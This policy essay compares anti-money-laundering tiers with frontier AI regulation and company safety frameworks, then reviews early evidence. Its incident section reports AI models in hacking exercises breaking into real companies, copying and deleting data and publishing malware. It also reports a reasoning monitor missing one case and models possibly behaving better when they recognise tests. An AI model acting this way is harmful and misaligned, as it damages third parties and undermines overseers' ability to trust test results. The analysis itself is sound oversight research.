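*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) uses records from the SWIFT payment network to study how payments changed after countries were listed. The number of payments that listed countries received from abroad fell by up to 10%, while the number they sent didn't change. The fall was more likely in payments from countries with weak anti-money-laundering institutions. This would fit launderers avoiding a country under scrutiny, but banks in weakly regulated countries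 may also have been losing their correspondent banks. The paper found only limited evidence of effects on trade or other flows.

Later studies differ on how much the lists matter. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates that grey-listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, and that countries recover only 40 to 70% of the loss after leaving the list. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) repeated earlier analyses of cross-border bank liabilities with more complete data, and the apparent effect of listing disappeared. Both results could be right, because payments and bank liabilities are different things.

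None of these estimates shows that dirty money went to unlisted countries. A payment that no longer reaches a listed country may have gone to a neighbouring country or may not have been made at all, and it may have been legal. The evidence that money moves to a lower tier is therefore weaker than the evidence that listing can reduce payments.

Launderers can also move value abroad through trade, when an exporter and an importer misstate the price of a shipment. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) estimates how stronger rules affect trade, using the fact that FATF evaluates countries in different years. It reports that trade between pairs of countries fell by 4% on average, mostly in goods that suit this kind of laundering. The fall was smaller where the two countries' rules became more alike. Detected laundering cases rose by 37%, but the paper found no measurable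 effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking. Criminals may have found other ways to use their money, or the extra cases may have been too few to affect their business.

### Out of bank accounts and into houses

The best evidence that money moves outside the regulated perimeter comes from tax evasion. From 2014, governments agreed to exchange bank account information automatically, under what became the Common Reporting Standard. A bank in Jersey would have to report a French customer's account, and the French tax office would learn of it. The standard covered financial assets but not property, so a house in London owned through a Jersey company went unreported.

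In *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?*, Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022) studied purchases of British property by foreign companies. Purchases from the tax havens most exposed to the standard rose after it came in. They estimate that 24 to 27% of the money that left tax havens because of the standard went into property. The shift into property is more certain than the percentage, which also depends on an estimate of how much money left. The revised version of the study, *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate* (2025), again concludes that offshore investors replaced financial assets with property.

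Many account holders didn't need to move their money to avoid reporting. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) examines leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man. Because of the agreement's design, the bank didn't have to review and report 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept there. One bank can't represent the whole offshore industry, but a study that counts only transfers would miss this gap.

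Britain partly closed the property gap after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 by requiring foreign companies that owned land to name their real owners in a public register. *The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) compares purchases by companies from tax havens with those by other foreign companies. Purchases from each haven fell by about £4.8 million a month, or roughly £5.6 billion in total by the end of 2023. Without the five havens that dominate the market, the fall was only about £480,000 a month per haven, or £550 million in total. Sanctions on Russians might explain some of the decline, but it persisted when the researchers excluded the havens that Russians favoured.

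They found no sign that buyers had switched to suspicious British companies. This is reassuring if the larger estimate, about £255 million a month, is right. But a switch on the scale of the smaller estimate, about £25 million a month, would be easy to miss among the roughly £6.3 billion a month that British companies were spending on property. Some owners had no need to switch, because they kept their names off the register.

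### American orders that changed little

The United States tried something similar on a smaller scale. In January 2016 FinCEN announced orders requiring title insurers, which protect buyers against defects in ownership, to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. ProMarket (2018) gives the initial thresholds as $1 million in Miami-Dade and $3 million in New York. FinCEN later extended the orders to 20 more counties.

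An early study by Hundtofte and Rantala found that such purchases fell by about 70%. But overall sales hardly changed, and Rantala told the Miami Herald that they weren't claiming the money had left the market. Buyers who had used shell companies may have found another way to buy. If so, the orders moved a large amount of money from a watched method of purchase to an unwatched one.

In *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022) reached a very different result with a longer run of the same data. They argue that the earlier study probably misclassified which buyers were companies. After correcting this, they found no lasting effect on the number or value of company cash purchases. They also found no shift to trusts, which the orders didn't cover, and no cluster of sales just below the reporting threshold. The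 same data do show buyers in New York clustering below the price at which a property tax applies, so the method can detect avoidance.

The most likely explanation is that buyers didn't fear the orders. By 2022 the government hadn't publicly linked any seizure or criminal investigation to the information it collected, and only law enforcement could see that information. Another possibility is that criminal purchases were too small a share of the market to show up in the totals, although Collin and colleagues think this less likely. The absence of displacement doesn't show that the policy worked, because buyers who can ignore a rule have no reason to move their purchases elsewhere. In October 2025 FinCEN extended the orders until the following March, when a broader reporting rule was due to replace them, according to ALTA's *FinCEN Renews Geographic Targeting Orders* (2025).

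### How much displacement would cancel the gain

Displacement is full when all the money driven out of a watched channel reappears in a less-watched one, and partial when only some does. Suppose stricter checks drive £100 million out of bank accounts and a quarter of it reappears in property, roughly the share Bomare and Le Guern Herry estimate. If a pound does as much harm in property as in a bank account, the checks have still prevented up to three quarters of the harm.

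But hidden money may do more harm in the new channel, for instance because police find it harder to trace and confiscate. The table shows how much harm the checks prevent under different assumptions, counting the harm done by £1 million in the original accounts as one unit.

| Share of the £100 million that reappears | Equally harmful in the new channel | Twice as harmful | Four times as harmful |
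|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | −100 |
| 100% | 0 | −100 | −300 |

With displacement of 24 to 27%, the money that moved would have to become about four times as harmful to cancel the gain. But the estimate covers only property. Other money may have gone into art, gold or crypto-assets, and if these together absorbed as much as property did, twice the harm would be enough. The estimate also concerns tax evaders, many of whom could declare their money and pay what they owed. Drug traffickers don't have that choice, so they may be more determined to find another route.

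In the earlier example of a supervisor with 1,000 firms, sending the inspectors to the low tier instead made sense only if more than 17 of the 20 high-tier cases (over 85%) moved there. Bomare and Le Guern Herry's estimate for property is about a quarter. No study here finds movement from a high tier to a low one on the scale the example requires, but none can measure it directly. No inspection plan would find cases that left the perimeter altogether.

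Displacement is usually partial, and one reason is that some channels are expensive and slow to use. Opening another bank account is cheap, which may be why business moved so completely between American banks. Buying a London house through an offshore company takes a large sum, lawyers and months of waiting, and the owner can't sell part of the house to pay a supplier. Offshore companies own about 1.25% of British homes but around 15% of the most expensive ones, according to VoxEU. A drug dealer with £20,000 in cash can't buy into that market. He has to keep the cash, spend it slowly or pay someone to launder it, and each of these makes his crime less profitable.

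Money that moves to a less-watched channel can be hard to bring back. Collin and colleagues cite an estimate that up to $45 billion entered British property through offshore companies between 2013 and 2016 to avoid bank account reporting. When Britain introduced its register several years later, new purchases fell, but existing owners didn't sell quickly. The number of properties held through tax havens declined by only about 5% relative to those held through other foreign companies.

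## How frontier AI rules assign models and developers to tiers

Laws on frontier AI sort models and their developers into tiers mostly by how much computation went into training a model, whereas anti-money-laundering rules sort customers and firms largely on the judgement of people who deal with them. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold is the amount above which a model or its developer takes on extra duties. Developers' own safety frameworks instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards.

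### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has two separate sets of tiers, one of which sorts AI systems by use. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and places heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. It sets a lighter duty for chatbots and image generators, which is to make clear that people are dealing with AI or its output. Most other uses carry no special duties.

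These tiers are only partly in force. The disclosure rules took effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai). National authorities will enforce most of the rules. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the European Commission which office would act as their contact point.

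The other set of tiers covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, puts the lower threshold at 10²³ operations. Above it, a provider has to document the model and have a copyright policy. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also place a model in this tier on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

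Providers in the upper tier must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code requires outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already accepted as safe or the provider can't find qualified evaluators. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to someone's health or property. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

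These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's AI Office can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three weeks after enforcement began, the office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers in the upper tier, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

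### The American states

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

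Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal deployment.

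The framework must describe how the developer sets its capability thresholds, but the law doesn't set them. A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. California therefore enforces tiers that the companies design, much as financial supervisors hold banks to risk methods the banks wrote themselves.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it the following March. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment replaced a compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The thresholds in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, now match California's. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and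 repeat violations can cost $3 million. Large developers also have to register with, and pay the costs of, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks' compliance with anti-money-laundering rules.

*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes an Illinois law signed in July 2026 as the only one in the United States that requires AI developers to undergo independent safety audits. The law's disclosure and whistleblower rules apply from January 2027, but the audits and large developers' duty to have a safety framework begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

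No federal law has overridden these rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order repealed none of them. A House draft from June 2026 would bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft would also override state laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the mix of state laws to remain after November's elections, though a federal standard may follow.

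### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before any of these laws required one. Each company tests its models for a few dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can improve itself. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards while still in development. An internal advisory group recommends a rating, and the company's leaders decide.

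Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework added one for harmful manipulation. When a model reaches a level, the company has to make a documented case that the risk is acceptable before releasing the model. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also has to do this before large-scale internal deployment.

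Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally assigned models to AI Safety Levels, named after laboratory biosafety levels. A February 2026 revision kept capability thresholds, including ones for weapons and automated AI research, and added regular public risk reports. It also separated the safeguards Anthropic promises to adopt on its own from those it thinks the whole industry needs.

### The regimes side by side

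| | EU: uses | EU: general-purpose models | California | New York (from 2027) | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the regime sorts | AI systems | Models | Models, then developers | As in California | Models |
| Measure | Intended use | Compute above 10²⁵, or equivalent capability or impact | Compute above 10²⁶, then revenue above $500 million | As in California | Dangerous abilities |
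| Who decides | Provider, using lists in the Act | Provider, but the Commission can overrule it | Developer | Developer | Company leaders |
| Duties in the top tier | Banned uses must stop; high-risk uses need risk controls and human oversight | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on internal deployment | As in California, plus registration and fees | Stronger safeguards before release, sometimes earlier |
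| Duties below it | Disclosure, or none | Documentation and copyright policy; none below about 10²³ | Basic facts and incident reports; none at or below 10²⁶ | As in California | Ordinary safeguards and further tests |
| What changes the tier | New use or amended list | More training, Commission decision or successful challenge | More training or revenue | As in California | New test results or a revised threshold |
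| Who checks | Mainly national authorities | AI Office | Emergency Services reviews incidents; Attorney General can sue | New state office and Attorney General | Company staff and board, sometimes outsiders |

Maximum penalties also differ. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million in the EU and up to $1 million per violation in California.

### One model in four stages

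Alder, an invented company, had revenue of $420 million last year. It trains a model called Kestrel with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and plans to stop there, but later adds 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Alder then lets Kestrel work on each question for much longer, and tests show that the model can now give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The following year, Alder's revenue passes $500 million, and in January the company moves up a tier in both states. The table treats New York's law as already in force and assumes Alder has a framework like those of the three large companies.

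| Stage | Training compute | EU | California and New York | Alder's own framework |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| First training | 9 × 10²⁵ | Systemic risk | Not covered | Below threshold |
| More training | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Systemic risk | Lower tier | Below threshold |
| More computation at use | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Systemic risk | Lower tier | Above threshold |
| Higher revenue | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Systemic risk | Upper tier | Above threshold |

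Kestrel becomes much more dangerous at the third stage, but the state laws don't require Alder to have a safety framework until the fourth, when only Alder's finances have changed. The extra training counts because both state laws add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total. If Alder had intended from the start to exceed 10²⁶, it would have been a frontier developer as soon as training began.

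EU rules cover Kestrel from the start, so its provider has to keep assessing the risks as the model improves. A model a tenth of the size would start in the lower tier, at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and move up when further training took it to 1.05 × 10²⁵. If Alder improved the smaller model only by letting it compute for longer in use, it would stay in the lower tier unless its capabilities alone qualified it for the higher one or the Commission moved it there.

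Alder's own framework responds to the dangerous change if Alder tests Kestrel again with the longer computation. A company that tested only the version it first trained would miss the change.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Only a handful of companies can afford to train the largest models, so a high compute threshold leaves regulators with few developers to supervise. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, in May 2026, three models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about 15 with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The real numbers are probably higher, because companies often keep their training compute secret. Even so, a regulator could examine every developer in the top tier each year, whereas British professional bodies review about a tenth of the firms they supervise.

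Compute also gives earlier notice than a capability test, which can't be run until there is a model. Developers have to reserve computers in advance, so the AI Act's preamble expects them to know early that they will cross the compute threshold. As Pinsent Masons explains, they must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will.

The third reason is to spare small developers. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to follow the most advanced models without "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The revenue test also protects them, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company could raise billions from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and remain in the lower tier because it had almost no revenue.

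*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable case for light duties, but it doesn't settle which developers should have them.

### What compute misses

A fixed compute threshold becomes less informative as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally dangerous one would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, well below the American threshold. In three years it would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's upper threshold too.

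Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. An earlier version of the RAISE Act explicitly covered distilled models, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released some in January 2025. CSIS points out that other techniques could produce small, powerful models that such a rule would miss. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a broader objection when he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

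The lawmakers who adopted compute thresholds accepted part of this criticism. SB 53 says that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require another law. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk because many people use it, or because of its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks.

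Compute can overstate danger as well. A large model may be bad at harmful tasks, and one that seemed alarming when it was new may look ordinary two years later. A sharp threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it, as launderers did with cash payments. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would be almost as capable as one trained with 10²⁶, but its developer would have no duties under SB 53. Outsiders can't easily tell which side of the line a model is on, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish training compute.

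The EU has the broadest powers to correct for these errors. The Commission can move a model into the higher tier despite its low compute, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. A provider can try to show that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, but only by arguing from the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

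California cannot reclassify an individual model. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, favouring tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Only the legislature can adopt the changes. New York's office can require more reporting and will recommend amendments from 2028, but the Act doesn't let it add a model below the threshold. A company can revise its own capability thresholds at any time, although California requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days.

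## Early evidence from AI on the three charges

California's law and the EU's powers to enforce its own law both took effect only in 2026, so nobody can yet compare AI tiers with incidents over several years, as researchers have tried to do for banks. Much of the detailed evidence also comes from one developer, Anthropic, because it publishes long risk reports and has let outsiders examine some of its internal data. A more secretive company could have a worse record unknown to outsiders.

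The record is short, so it helps to separate three grades of evidence. Documents *show* that a charge is right if they establish both the problem and its link to the way rules or companies sort models. They are *suggestive* if the problem is real but could easily have another cause. Evidence is *absent* if no public document records the problem.

### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into outside computer systems on their own. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, while gathering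 records for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models.

All four incidents happened in security exercises built by the same outside company. Each exercise required a model to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic describes the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped once it recognised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems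 after it was unable to abandon the task.

Meta and Google had similar accidents. Both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, whose testers had connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose, where it then took unauthorised actions.

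Nobody had built a tier or threshold to catch this. Capability thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs, but the testers in these exercises had deliberately left the safeguards off, as is normal when measuring what a model can do. The harm therefore came from the kind of test that helps decide a model's tier. The state laws target much larger events, and nothing Anthropic reported came near California's definition of catastrophic risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 risk report left cyberattacks out of its core threats.

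A higher tier would probably have made little difference. Anthropic already regarded these models as able hackers, and the exercises were meant to measure how able. It did not expect the models to carry on when the evidence suggested that their targets were real. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and also reports recklessness, where the models kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It had described milder forms of both in earlier publications, so only the severity was a surprise. Anthropic had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. It has now added one, much as FATF extended its standards to crypto exchanges after criminals had been using Bitcoin for years.

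These incidents show that pre-release testing missed a serious risk. They are only suggestive evidence against tiering, because testers would have exposed the same faulty set-up to the internet under a rule that required identical tests for every model. A tiered regime could have prevented the harm if its top tier had required testers to isolate such exercises and check the isolation before starting.

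Anthropic's first explanation was also too generous. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the exercises with altered evidence and concluded that it should not have taken the reasoning at face value. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident for much the same reason when Anthropic tested it on the old records, though other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. NatWest's investigators made a comparable mistake when they closed alerts about Fowler Oldfield on the word of the manager responsible for the account.

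Later models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic credits changes in training but is cautious because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK institute disagrees with Anthropic about why the newer models behaved better. The alternative explanation is that the models recognise when they are being tested. If so, a low risk rating based on tests would be a poor guide to how a model behaves outside them, just as a bank's conduct during an announced inspection is a poor guide to its conduct during the rest of the year.

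### Finding six runs in 141,000

Random inspection would have found these incidents slowly. The first three that Anthropic found involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of those six.

Anthropic could instead search everything. After finding the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million records, including many from outside its security tests. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no incidents as serious beyond the four already known. This suggests such events were rare, but an earlier search had missed one of the four, and this one relied on Anthropic's own model as the reviewer. METR has an agreement to investigate independently, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

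Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September after the incidents, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", and gives the incidents as the reason. The same tests supported both labels, so one can reasonably ask whether either meant much. But the company at least changed a rating in response to an event, which many of the bank supervisors in the European Banking Authority's reviews had trouble doing.

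A second correction involved a familiar danger and a familiar safeguard. Anthropic discovered that its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, had had a gap for eleven months. It then revised its past rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. Neither this rating nor the one for misalignment rose above "low". As with the payments that TD Bank left unmonitored, the control covered less than its owner's risk assessment assumed, though TD's managers knew about their gap and Anthropic apparently did not.

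### A jump that tests might miss

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the first if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. In November 2026, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second threshold.

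Part of the evidence came from teams of specialists who worked on difficult scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it. The equivalent estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still often misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

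Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic has not explained what result would have changed it. He expects a step change at some point, when someone finds a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

Arithmetic supports part of this worry. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will finish about 3% of such projects. At 80% it will finish about 11%, and at 90% about 35%. Testers who measured single steps would see steady progress while the chance of finishing the whole project rose more than tenfold, and those who measured only finished projects would see little progress until late. Anthropic's exercise partly combines the two approaches, since it scores whole reports as well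 as time saved.

No public document records a jump that biology tests missed, so that version of the charge lacks evidence. Mowshowitz is right to raise a weakness in the method before it has caused a known failure, but the warning is not evidence that a failure has occurred.

### A number just under two

A more specific example of the charge about paperwork comes from Anthropic's safety policy, which contains a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

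In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a fuller, private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

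METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold, and it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR also made its own estimate, for which its staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Brinsa report how much the figure depends on the method.

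| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic's public report, August 2026 | Below 2 |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores with other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

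These measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally correct, but it gave only the side of the threshold the estimate fell on, not how close it was. This shows that a threshold can shape what a company discloses, since the sentence refers directly to the factor of two. It is only suggestive evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid crossing the threshold, because an honest analyst who had to answer yes or no, and who believed the estimate was a little high, might have written the same thing.

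The earlier risk report, from February, had a more basic weakness. In May METR found that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, because the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it automated all of it. Later figures support METR's doubts about surveys. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about 12 times on average, while METR estimated the gain in the company's overall progress at about two times.

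Anthropic told METR that it would revise the February report, and it had already revised an earlier report on sabotage after METR reviewed a draft. So the documents change when a competent outsider reads them. It is harder to tell whether safety improves as a result. The same difficulty arose with European bank supervisors, who were better at writing the strategies they lacked than at working with other agencies.

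### Who checks the reports

METR depends on the cooperation of the company it assesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from learning how to speed up their AI research. That is a real concern, but the redactions also prevent the public from checking the central finding. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

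Other reviewers had narrower access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a bank examiner who needed the bank's permission to publish would struggle to appear independent.

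METR's reviews are not scores on a common scale either, so they can't be used to rank Anthropic against its competitors. Regulators have also had little time to judge what companies file with them, so it is too early to say whether filings under these laws are mostly box-ticking.

AI research ability is becoming harder to measure. Some of Anthropic's best tests of it no longer separate one model from the next because the models do too well on them, and METR has had similar trouble (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Even a developer acting in good faith can keep running such a test and filing the results long after they have stopped being informative.

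### A threshold declared early

There is also evidence against the charge. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind because the August report contained new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose, including an eleven-month gap in a safeguard. A company writing only to satisfy a reviewer would be unlikely to disclose such a gap.

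Then, in November, Anthropic declared a threshold met before it had to. In its first filing for a public sale of shares, the company had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated research. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not claim to have observed enough acceleration from current models to meet it.

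Anthropic's decision followed its own policy, which counts expected progress as well as observed progress. Banks' ratings, by contrast, rest mostly on cases already detected. A threshold that a company can cross based on a forecast gives some protection against a risk that has no past cases.

It is less clear how much the framework contributed. The amended filing came five days after METR published its assessment, and companies can be sued for misleading investors in such filings. Either METR's assessment or the risk of a lawsuit might have produced the declaration without any safety policy. The company's technical documents also lagged behind. The system card it released with Mythos 5.2 on 9 November did not treat the threshold as met, and Mowshowitz objected strongly to that omission. On balance, the evidence that AI tiers reward paperwork over safety is suggestive, but this episode is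 a substantial exception. It would be a stronger one if Anthropic changed its safeguards as a result.

### Models that stay inside the company

Activity is displaced only if it moves in response to a rule. A lot of AI activity takes place where regulators and the public see little, but most of it is there for other reasons.

Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them, which limits what outsiders can know. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. One of the four test incidents also involved an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5.

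METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot external assessment of the AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. California's reporting duty for internal deployment also covers some of this use.

The documents therefore show that important activity happens out of public view, but there is no evidence that rules pushed it there. Developers have other reasons to use models internally. They have to run a model to test it, and a model that speeds up research is valuable to them whether or not anyone else may use it. Rules on release could strengthen the incentive to keep models in-house. To detect this, a researcher would need to compare how long companies kept similar models internal before and after the rules, and companies seldom publish the dates needed for this comparison.

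### Open models and refused requests

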